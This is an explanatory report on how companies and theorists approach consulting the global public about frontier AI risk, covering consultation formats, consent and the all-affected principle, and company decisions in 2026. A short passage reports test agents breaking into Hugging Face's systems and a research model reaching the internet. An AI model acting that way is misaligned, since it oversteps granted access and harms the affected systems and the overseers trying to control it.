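# Consulting the global public on frontier AI risk decisions

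## What public consultation on AI means and which exercises have been run

A public consultation is an organised process in which a decision-maker asks the public for views before deciding. Governments hold them on new roads, power stations and laws. Since 2022 a few technology companies have held their own, and since 2023 these consultations have covered artificial intelligence, with questions about how a chatbot should answer, what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) may do without asking, and what people hope for and fear from the technology.

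The reason to consult the public is that a handful of companies make the decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their leaders say that it carries catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. In September 2026 two of those leaders said that the choices should not be theirs alone. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and counted the time needed for public deliberation among the reasons to slow development. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that poor management could make AI a risk to humanity as a whole. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the same meeting that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco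 alone" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He also warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (The New Republic, *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"*), and wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape the decisions. Legislation is one way to do that, and the companies' own consultations, which began several years before the speeches, are another.

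### The forms of consultation

Consultations differ in who takes part, in what the participants do, and in how much power the result has over the decision.

In an open comment process, the decision-maker publishes a proposal or a form, and anyone who hears of it can respond. Participants choose themselves, so even a large number of comments may come entirely from campaigners. US federal agencies take comments on draft regulations this way. They must consider the comments but need not follow the majority view. A company that collects feedback through a form has no duty to consider the feedback. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) lists feedback forms among the ways the company gathers outside views.

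In an opinion survey, a pollster draws a sample meant to resemble the population. Respondents answer fixed questions alone, in minutes, using what they already know. The results measure opinion and have no formal power. In late 2025, Anthropic used the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States, and published the answers as *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). Open-ended interviews are similar to surveys, except that respondents answer in their own words. This used to limit how many people could take part, but software can now conduct the interviews and sort the replies into themes.

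Online voting on statements lets participants write part of the questionnaire. Each person votes on short statements, some written by other participants, and can add a new one for others to vote on. On the website All Our Ideas, voters choose between two statements at a time. On Polis, a similar site, they agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and the software groups people who voted alike. Organisers can open the vote to anyone with the link or recruit a sample first. The result is a ranking of the statements or a map of who agrees with whom, which the decision-maker may use as it likes.

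A deliberative poll adds learning and discussion to a survey. Meta has run several with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to Meta, polling firms recruit a sample in each country, and the organisers survey it. Participants then study briefing materials, which the Stanford lab and other outside experts help to prepare, and talk in groups of eight to ten on a video platform with an AI moderator. Between discussions they put questions to a panel of experts. At the end they take the survey again, so the organisers can measure how opinions changed. Participants do not have to reach agreement, and they do not write a joint text. The sponsor receives the survey results and the main themes of the discussions, and makes the decision itself.

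Members of a citizens' assembly meet over weeks or months, hear from experts and draft recommendations. Organisers choose them by sortition, a lottery that usually has quotas so that the group resembles the population. A small group that mirrors a population and learns about and discusses an issue is called a mini-public, a term that also covers the sample in a deliberative poll. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who designs citizens' assemblies, points to Ireland's assemblies and France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as tested examples in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. At least one assembly has dealt with AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes an AI Assembly of forty randomly chosen US residents who met online over eight days to discuss the potential harms of AI in health care, search, face recognition and public administration.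 Assemblies normally advise, though the authority that convened one may promise to respond to its recommendations or to put them to parliament or the voters.

A referendum is open to the whole electorate. Voters do little more than answer a question that someone else has worded, though they can have the final decision. Some referendums are only advisory in law, but where a constitution requires one, as Ireland's does for every amendment, the result is binding.

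Organisers can also use these forms in sequence. Landemore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through the chatbots people already use, which could produce a draft within months. People would then correct the draft through live online deliberation. National and local assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and would pass their results to a global assembly.

### Arnstein's ladder

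A standard scale for how much influence a consultation gives the public comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, and her cases were urban renewal and anti-poverty schemes whose officials had to involve the residents. She sorted what the officials did into eight rungs, according to how far the residents could determine the outcome.

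The bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder is manipulation, where officials seat residents on powerless committees in order to claim their support. The second is therapy, where officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them. Arnstein called both of these non-participation. She called the next three rungs tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to residents. Consultation, the fourth rung, also lets residents speak, through surveys, meetings and hearings, but with no assurance that anyone will heed them. Placation gives a few residents seats and the right to advise, while officials keep the right to decide. Residents begin to gain power only at partnership, where they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. Under delegated power, residents hold a majority or a veto, and under citizen control, the top rung,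 they run the programme.

Arnstein uses "consultation" more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies the word to exercises on several rungs of her ladder. Open comment and opinion surveys belong on her fourth rung, consultation. A deliberative poll whose sponsor promises nothing also belongs there, however good its briefings and discussions, because the ladder measures how much power people have, not how carefully they form their views. An assembly whose recommendations a government may reject reaches placation at most. A binding referendum is harder to place because it gives voters something like delegated power over a single question, while whoever words that question keeps control of agenda-setting, the choice of which questions and options the public gets to consider.

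### The exercises that companies have run

Meta held public forums on other subjects before it held any on AI. A pilot in 2022 brought together 257 people from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States to discuss climate misinformation. A far larger forum that December discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual-reality spaces that Meta was then developing. Meta then used the same format for two forums on generative AI, which produces text and images. The first asked about the principles behind chatbots' guidance and advice, according to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and the second was about AI agents, according to its *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. In November 2025 other firms, including Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, joined Meta in a forum on AI agents, which Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI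 Agents* calls the first effort of its kind between major companies.

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering, through its non-profit parent, ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applicants competed, and McKay's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say in Steering Powerful AI* reports that the winning teams had members in 12 countries. The table below includes the programme, although its participants were designers of consultations and the public took part only when the teams tested their ideas.

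Within weeks, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tries to connect public input to decisions about AI, put questions directly to the public. In its June 2023 online vote on All Our Ideas, participants ranked statements about AI safety and submitted their own. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, which meant it would consider the results and respond to them but did not promise to follow them. That year the organisation also worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans helped to write a model constitution, a written set of principles for how an AI model should behave, and the partners trained a model on it, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*.

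OpenAI's version of a constitution is its Model Spec. In OpenAI's collective alignment exercise, published in August 2025, participants ranked four candidate answers to each of five to twenty prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. Researchers then compared the rankings with what the Spec implied.

Anthropic ran its two largest exercises at the end of 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents conversations that Claude users had with an AI interviewer in December, in 70 languages. The Public Record survey overlapped with it in time but drew on the general public of one country, including people who never use AI.

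| Sponsor | Date | Participants | Countries | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 countries | How far platform owners are responsible for protecting people against bullying and harassment in the metaverse |
| OpenAI (Democratic Inputs grants) | Launched May 2023, reported January 2024 | 10 teams | Team members in 12 countries | What democratic process could decide the rules that AI systems follow |
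| OpenAI, with the Collective Intelligence Project | June 2023 | 1,000 | United States | What participants most want to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public" |
| Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project (Collective Constitutional AI) | 2023 | About 1,000 | United States | What principles of behaviour the public wants AI to follow |
| Meta | October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide the way generative AI engages with users |
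| Meta | October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should offer proactive, personalised experiences, and how agents and users should interact |
| OpenAI (collective alignment) | Published August 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Which of four answers to a prompt is best, and why |
| Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash, Microsoft and others (industry-wide forum) | November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How people should use AI agents, and where users see most value in them |
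| Anthropic (Public Record) | November–December 2025, published June 2026 | 51,993 | United States | What people hope for and fear from AI, and who should govern it |
| Anthropic (interviews with Claude users) | December 2025, published March 2026 | 80,508 | 159 countries | What users want from AI, whether it has delivered, and what scares them |

Some of these counts differ between sources. Meta reports 6,488 participants in the metaverse forum, while *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives "more than 6,300" deliberators. Landemore says each of Meta's two generative AI forums had more than 1,000 participants, but Meta reports 887 for 2024. Anthropic reports "almost 81,000" interviews; the exact number and the wording of the questions in the last row come from The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually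 want*.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs its own consultations, called Global Dialogues, which combine surveys with deliberation. In 2025 it held six, with more than 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*, and Meta and Cohere were among those that used the findings. For 2026 it planned to add more countries in the Global South and to consult the same people again over time.

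Both company exercises that appeared in 2026 used fieldwork from 2025. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly and extend it beyond the United States. It is unclear whether the industry-wide forum has had a successor. Meta's list of forums, updated in March 2026, ends with the November 2025 forum, and *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, included no later one as of May 2026.

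## Whether a consultation seeks consent, a shared decision or advice

A company that says the public must have a say may want people's permission to expose them to a danger, may be offering them a share in the decision, or may only want to hear what they think before it decides alone. The same consultation can serve one of these purposes well and fail at another. For example, 1,000 well-chosen people can give excellent advice, but they can give permission only for themselves. So whoever runs or judges a consultation has to settle first which of the three purposes it is for.

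### Consent to an imposed risk

A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that almost never goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* compares this requirement with a central defence of democracy, that a large number of voters can be wiser than an expert. That defence doesn't apply to a single patient with no medical training, who can still refuse the operation. The patient's veto therefore cannot depend on being right about medicine, and seems to come simply from the fact that it is the patient's body.

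The same idea applies to dangers outside hospitals. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out. Most people would still think the gunman wronged the stranger, who had not agreed to the risk. Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the harms of technology, makes the same complaint about AI. In remarks that the South African news site Daily Maverick quoted in 2026, he said that about six people are determining the future for eight billion "without their consent". Harris claims that the leaders of the top laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 20%. He names nobody who holds that figure, but his complaint about consent would be much the same if the chance were 1%.

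But an unlimited right not to be put at risk would forbid nearly everything, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. One is that imposing a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The other is to allow the risk but require whoever imposes it to pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right looks untenable unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

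Compensation cannot help with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A threshold for acceptable risk might help, but people who care mainly about individuals could reasonably set it at a different level from people who care about the survival of humanity. A one-in-100,000 chance of death is small for any one person. But if a single decision creates that chance of killing all eight billion people at once, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths, and the bad outcome would leave no survivors and no later generations.

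Suppose a company asks everyone in the world to consent to a risk that is above any sensible threshold. If 99.9999% of eight billion people agreed, 8,000 would still refuse. Patients who refuse surgery can go home while surgeons operate on the others, but a risk of extinction falls on everyone, so honouring one refusal means stopping for everyone. Unanimity is also extremely unlikely. Even if people decided independently, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below about one in 11.5 billion for a unanimous yes to be more likely than not. Children, who are more than a quarter of the world's people, cannot give informed consent at all.

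A veto can also harm other people. Someone dying of a disease that faster AI research might cure has reason to accept a risk that a healthy person would turn down. If the decision required unanimity, the healthy person's refusal would settle it for both. Such a rule protects people from new dangers but not from the harm of leaving things as they are.

One could soften the veto by giving each person power in proportion to what they stand to lose. That may be a fair way to decide, but it no longer requires anyone's permission.

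### Substitutes for actual consent

If nobody can obtain everyone's consent, a majority vote is the obvious substitute, but it needs its own justification. Majorities bind minorities in parliaments, clubs and shareholders' meetings, where the members already belong to a body that has the right to decide for them. Humanity has no such body. A two-thirds vote in favour would override about 2.7 billion people, who could reasonably ask who had given the other voters authority over their lives. There may be a good answer, but it would have to come from a theory of shared decisions.

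Another candidate is hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient. They cannot ask, the patient may die if they wait, and the operation is for the patient's benefit. An AI company can ask at least some of the people it puts at risk, and it expects to profit. Many of those people would probably refuse.

In a more philosophical version, a risk is acceptable if it comes on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. This is a useful test of whether the terms are fair: who gets the benefits, what precautions the company takes, and whether it could achieve the same benefits more safely. But whoever applies the test has to imagine other people's objections, so a company in San Francisco would be guessing what a farmer in Bangladesh could reasonably reject. The company could improve its guess by asking farmers in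 Bangladesh. Their answers would be evidence about what is fair, but the farmers who did not take part would still not have consented.

The same goes for samples in general. A sample can show how many people would consent, but the people in it cannot consent for everyone else. Suppose a pollster drew 1,000 people perfectly at random from the whole world and every one of them agreed. The pollster could then be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of humanity would refuse, but that could still mean 24 million people. Even a perfect forecast would not replace consent, just as a surgeon who knows that 99% of patients accept an operation still has to ask the next one. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users, about one for every 99,000 people alive, and nobody outside the interviews had appointed those users to speak for them.

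Individual consent does have a place in a company's dealings with individuals when a person's refusal affects only that person. For example, a user can refuse to let a company train models on their conversations, and the company can leave their data out.

Even if everyone could consent, consent would still leave people without much of the influence they might want. They can only accept or refuse a proposal that somebody else has prepared, and they have no part in working out alternatives, such as a slower schedule or a different safeguard. Companies have also mostly asked the public how to build AI rather than whether to build it.

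### Who would share the decision

In a shared decision, people give up the veto. Those who lose the vote accept the result because they had a fair part in making it, but that only works if the right people took part. Political theorists call the difficulty of deciding who should take part the boundary problem. *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) describes it as the question of who should be entitled to participate in which democratic decision. A vote cannot settle this question, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Some theorists, including Frederick Whelan, have concluded that there is no principled answer and that every democracy rests on earlier, undemocratic decisions about its membership.

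The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, developed a very broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

To see why he made it so broad, suppose a town is voting on whether to build a chemical plant upstream of a village. The villagers seem to have a claim to a vote only if the town votes yes, since otherwise nothing happens to them, so nobody could tell who was entitled to vote until the votes were in. Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome would probably affect. The same problem arises when the options are chosen, because whoever writes the list can exclude people by leaving off the options that would affect them. So he counts everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would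 probably affect.

That is nearly everyone, for nearly every decision. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts this and argues that in an ideal world everyone would have a vote on everything. He grants that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is. He argues that including people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they would vote at random and not affect the result. This assumes that people vote only on their interests, but they also vote out of loyalty, religious conviction and dislike of the other side. Critics also object that a principle that includes everybody no longer draws a boundary, which is what theorists wanted it to do.

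The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which the people who are subject to a decision, as citizens are to a law, should have a say in it. This seems more manageable, but it depends on what "subject" means. Andrić (2020) distinguishes being legally bound from being coerced, and argues that both readings lead to the wrong conclusion in some cases, such as when one state's authorities help another's to enforce its rules. If being bound by a law entitles a person to vote on it, the principle would also give many foreigners a vote. In his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states claim the right to punish foreigners for acts committed abroad, including counterfeiting the state's currency and planning terrorism.

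For frontier AI, the all-subjected principle excludes too many people. A company does not command anyone by training a model. A woman in Lagos who might die as a result is not legally bound by the company's decision or by most of the American laws that govern the company, and nobody is coercing her in the ordinary sense. On a strict reading, she has no claim to a say in a decision that could kill her, which is hard to accept. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude more generally, in *Enfranchising all subjected*, that the all-subjected principle works best as one part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

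### Why extinction makes the affected group everyone

The all-affected principle is usually hard to apply because it is unclear who counts as affected. For example, it is hard to say how much a new airport must disturb someone's sleep before that person deserves a vote on it. But if one possible outcome of a decision is that everybody dies, the decision affects everybody, and even a much narrower version of the principle than Goodin's would include them. The only way to shrink the group is to deny that the risk is real. A sceptic about AI risk can do that, but company heads who tell the UN Security Council that the risk is real cannot.

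Extinction also makes it simpler to decide how much each vote should count. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses whether people's votes should be weighted by how much a decision affects them. For most decisions, that would produce very unequal votes and disputes about who has more at stake. When everyone stands to lose their life, the weights would be roughly equal. One could object that a child would lose more years than a pensioner. In a chapter of Bowman's collection, Axel Gosseries examines arguments of that kind for giving older voters less weight and finds that they face serious objections.

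Goodin wants decisions to stay at the most local level that can handle them well, with a worldwide electorate only for matters that affect everyone. The case for including the whole world therefore applies to particular decisions, such as whether to train a system that its makers think could escape human control. It is much weaker for decisions about a chatbot's manners, and for most of the subjects that companies have consulted on so far.

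Future generations have a stake too, since extinction would prevent them from existing, and they cannot vote. Goodin doubts that living people could act as personal guardians for descendants 300 years away, whom they will never know. He would prefer legal limits on what present majorities may do, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future to complain when majorities exceed them. He also holds that no majority has the authority to commit some acts, such as genocide, because they go against the reasons for counting votes. If he is right, a worldwide vote in favour of a large extinction risk might not justify taking it.

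David Miller, in another chapter of Bowman's collection, criticises both principles and would have theorists ask what political equality and solidarity require, rather than who is affected. Solidarity would be hard to achieve in a worldwide electorate. People accept losing a vote partly because they trust the winners to take some account of them, and it is hard to see why a losing region would trust several billion strangers to do so. This argument counts more against a world parliament than against giving the woman in Lagos any influence.

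Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *The Principle of Affected Interests* (2013) that people should be able to influence any organisation that regularly or deeply affects their interests, including private corporations. For Fung, influence can be direct, when people take part themselves, or indirect, when they delegate someone to act for them. It can also be passive, through social structures or culture. A worldwide referendum is therefore not the only way to meet the principle. But the influence has to be real, and people have very little influence over a company that can ignore what they tell it without consequence.

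Frazier (2026), *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, sketches a scheme that would count as a shared decision. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. To win federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of the three. This would give the council actual power over companies, which none of the consultations run so far has given its participants. But only Americans could sit on the council, although the models would be used around the world. The council would also choose only how models should behave, and would have no say over whether a company should train a more dangerous one.

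### Advice, with the decision left where it was

In the third kind of consultation, the public tells the decision-maker what it values and what it knows, and the decision-maker decides. Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums and is now at IBM, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the public "defines the values and the priorities" and experts work out how to carry them out.

The standard for advice is easier to meet because advice does not need to come from everyone. It needs to reflect accurately what people think and to include something the company did not already know. A good sample can show what people think, and individuals can add new information. A nurse in a rural clinic may know which warnings her colleagues ignore, and an engineer at a power station may know what would fail first in a cyberattack. Their information is useful even if they have no vote. Missing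 people still matter, because a sample that leaves out those without internet access, for example, gives the company a distorted picture, and the company may not notice.

The best argument for asking the public about values is that experts have no special authority over them. The chance that an experiment will destroy the world is a scientific question, but how large a chance is acceptable is a value judgment. The physicist Adrian Kent drew this distinction in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, after fellow physicists had published reassurances that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Kent objected that the laboratories had in effect let the scientists they chose to consult apply their own standards of acceptable risk, which might be sincere and careful and still differ from most people's. He also thought that some of the scientists had not been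 careful and had overlooked elementary arguments for stricter limits.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism of the study of human extinction in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small, unrepresentative group was judging these risks on everyone's behalf, and that its most influential members shared a "techno-utopian" outlook, which places great value on a technologically advanced far future. Someone with that outlook may count a failure to develop advanced technology as a catastrophe in its own right, and so accept dangers in developing it that other people would refuse. Cremer and Kemp wanted many more people to take part in judging the risks. Their argument shows why a company should not treat its own staff's tolerance for risk as if it were everyone's. It does not show that the public would estimate probabilities better than specialists, and the public may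 well estimate them worse.

Rose's division of labour leaves "issues beyond public view", such as national security, to experts. This is a weakness for frontier AI, because many of the gravest questions, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, are also questions of national security. The exception could exclude the public from the decisions that put people in danger and leave them to advise on the rest.

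He also expects consultation to rebuild trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 while it adopted new digital tools for public participation. But much else happened in Taiwan in those six years, including a change of governing party. Trust is also only perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decider has the right to decide. A company could become much more trusted without gaining any normative legitimacy, which means actually having that right.

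### The objection that this is a job for elected governments

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, gives five objections in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The call rests on weak grounds, because AI as such does not create the kind of need for legitimation that participation would meet. Participation duplicates existing institutions. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices. It is morally short-sighted, because a participating public overlooks things too. And it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call. Himmelreich would prefer to make existing institutions of government more democratic.

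Much of this is persuasive for ordinary AI products. If a bank uses software to screen loan applications, there are already lending laws and officials to enforce them, and a citizens' panel on the software might add little except expense. Some of the objections also don't apply to advice, because a company can ask a sample of people a few important questions without involving more people in every decision. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common objections to democratising AI are plausible-looking misconceptions. They also observe that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. This explains part of the quarrel, since someone can object to mass participation in design without objecting to asking the world how much risk of extinction it would accept.

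The objection rests on a more general view that the public should express its wishes through elected governments, not through companies. Voters choose a government, which passes laws that bind companies and can compel them to stop. Voters can also remove the government. A company's consultation has neither of these advantages.

Most of the people at risk cannot vote in the countries where the companies are. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, and the other 96% have no vote there, however much an American company's decision may affect them. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl reported a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should take part in US elections because the results affected them so profoundly. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the suggestion as absurd, and Goodin thinks the idea troubled him. Other countries can regulate the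 AI products sold in their own markets, but that would not protect them from a catastrophe that began in a data centre in Texas.

Fung also argues for looking beyond the state because governments may no longer be able to protect their citizens against powerful companies and events abroad. He acknowledges that this is an empirical claim and that he gives people who reject it no reason to change their view. For frontier AI, the evidence is mixed. The US government clearly has the legal power to stop an American company, but it is much less certain that it would use that power for the sake of people who cannot vote for it.

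Still, a gap in representation does not mean that companies should fill it. An elected government negotiating a treaty has a better claim to speak for its people than a few hundred participants a company recruited. The reply to Himmelreich is strongest as an argument for international agreements, with consultation advising both the negotiators and the companies.

*Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010) offers a more hopeful way to see the company exercises. It points out that votes for everyone came very late in the history of democracy within states. Early steps included limiting the sovereign's arbitrary power and making the sovereign accountable to a limited group of other people. A consultation could be a step of that sort if the company had to answer to somebody for what it did with the result. As things stand, a consultation can supply advice but not consent, however many people take part.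 It could become part of a shared decision only if the company gave up some of its power, or a law took some away, before the answers came in.

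## Choosing which decisions the public is asked about

A consultation can only inform the decisions it asks about. A company could ask a perfectly representative sample of the world's people how friendly a chatbot should be and follow their answer exactly, yet give them no say in whether it exposes them to a catastrophe. One test of a consultation is therefore whether it asks about any of the decisions that create or limit that danger.

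### The decisions that create or limit catastrophic risk

A frontier AI company makes roughly six decisions about risk that the public could be asked about. It decides whether to train a more capable model and what level of risk is acceptable, for example how small the chance has to be that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It decides which safeguards it must have before release, and whether and to whom to release the model. It also decides how fast to go from one model to the next, and when to pause.

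All six involve both technical questions and value judgments. Engineers can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but deciding what refusal rate is high enough is a value judgment. Four cases from 2026 show who made such judgments.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if they outgrew its safety procedures. In February, Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 and promised to publish roadmaps and risk reports, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance, according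 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. The argument about competitors may still be right, but in making it Anthropic judges on everyone else's behalf that they are better off if it adds to the danger carefully than if it stands aside.

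OpenAI made a similar judgement when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Whether that rate and the other safeguards are sufficient depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and OpenAI decided that for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and declined to name the organisations.

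OpenAI also decided when to restart training after two pauses. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when it judged that its own new safety requirements were in place. In September, a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed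 the company's internal systems earlier in the year and found other weaknesses, but had not verified its fixes.

The fourth decision involved a government. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of frontier AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies regulate themselves. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the accord appears to give federal approval to regular meetings where the companies would set safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building their own body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting.

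As far as the published accounts show, none of the four decisions was put to the public. Reports of Anthropic's change mention executives and a board member. OpenAI's announcements describe benchmarks, expert assessments and testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards. In August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which defines its risk thresholds. It said it would "involve external organizations" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026) but did not mention the public. Austin complains that officials and executives settled the terms of the accord in private meetings, without a public vote.

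Companies have acted just as independently when they chose caution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. People who want a slowdown may welcome both decisions, but they had no part in making them.

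A consultation might have produced answers the companies did not want. Austin cites one poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These polls collected quick answers from one country, and they do not show what people would give up for a pause.

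### What the companies asked about

Most of the company exercises were about how chatbots and agents should behave. Anthropic's large survey and its interviews were broader, but they sought general opinions about the technology and did not ask the public about any of the six decisions.

Product behaviour is a reasonable subject for consultation, and some rules for agents, such as when they must ask permission, might even reduce the danger. But OpenAI has said that the public's role should go further. In May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of decisions about deploying the most powerful systems. In November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future* described how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer". It proposed technical standards for slowing down but no procedure for society to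 answer that question.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would leave release decisions with the companies. A US government testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

### The 2023 vote on AI risks

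The Collective Intelligence Project's online vote in June 2023 came closer than any other exercise to the decisions about catastrophic risk. OpenAI was its committed audience. The project asked participants about safety directly and let them write part of the agenda.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an effort to learn which risks of language models the US public wanted to measure and reduce, and how. The organisers focused on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, because tests are specific enough for companies to act on and developers can add new ones as new concerns arise. Policymakers also had little information about how the models behaved.

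Before the vote opened, the organisers wrote 92 statements so that the first participants would have something to judge. Each statement completed a prompt about AI safety that ended with "I want to make sure…". They covered the kinds of harm, the people affected, and who should measure and reduce the risks. One was that the model "does not pretend to be human".

The organisers then recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the census by age, gender, income and region, and told them that the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Participants voted on pairs of statements on the All Our Ideas website. They could also submit new statements, which joined the pool if they passed moderation. Over two weeks the pool grew to 136 statements, 44 of them from participants.

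A pool of 136 statements contains 9,180 possible pairs, far too many for one person to judge. This vote, a pairwise wiki survey, therefore combines everyone's choices. The software scores each statement based on its wins and losses, so a score of 67 means roughly that the statement won two out of three contests. The table paraphrases the highest- and lowest-ranked statements.

| Position | "I want to make sure…" | Score |
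|---|---|---|
| Top five | People fully understand what AI models are and how they work, because overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| | There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| | Controls can check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| | AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about what each part does | 63 |
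| Bottom five | People do not get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| | The model does (presumably "doesn't") just repeat what the user will agree with | 37 |
| | AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| | AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| | Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

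Participants wrote all of the top five statements. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in 330. Participants' statements entered the pool later and so probably collected fewer votes, which makes very high and very low scores more likely. Even so, the result is good evidence that the organisers' list left out things people cared about, or worded them in ways people liked less.

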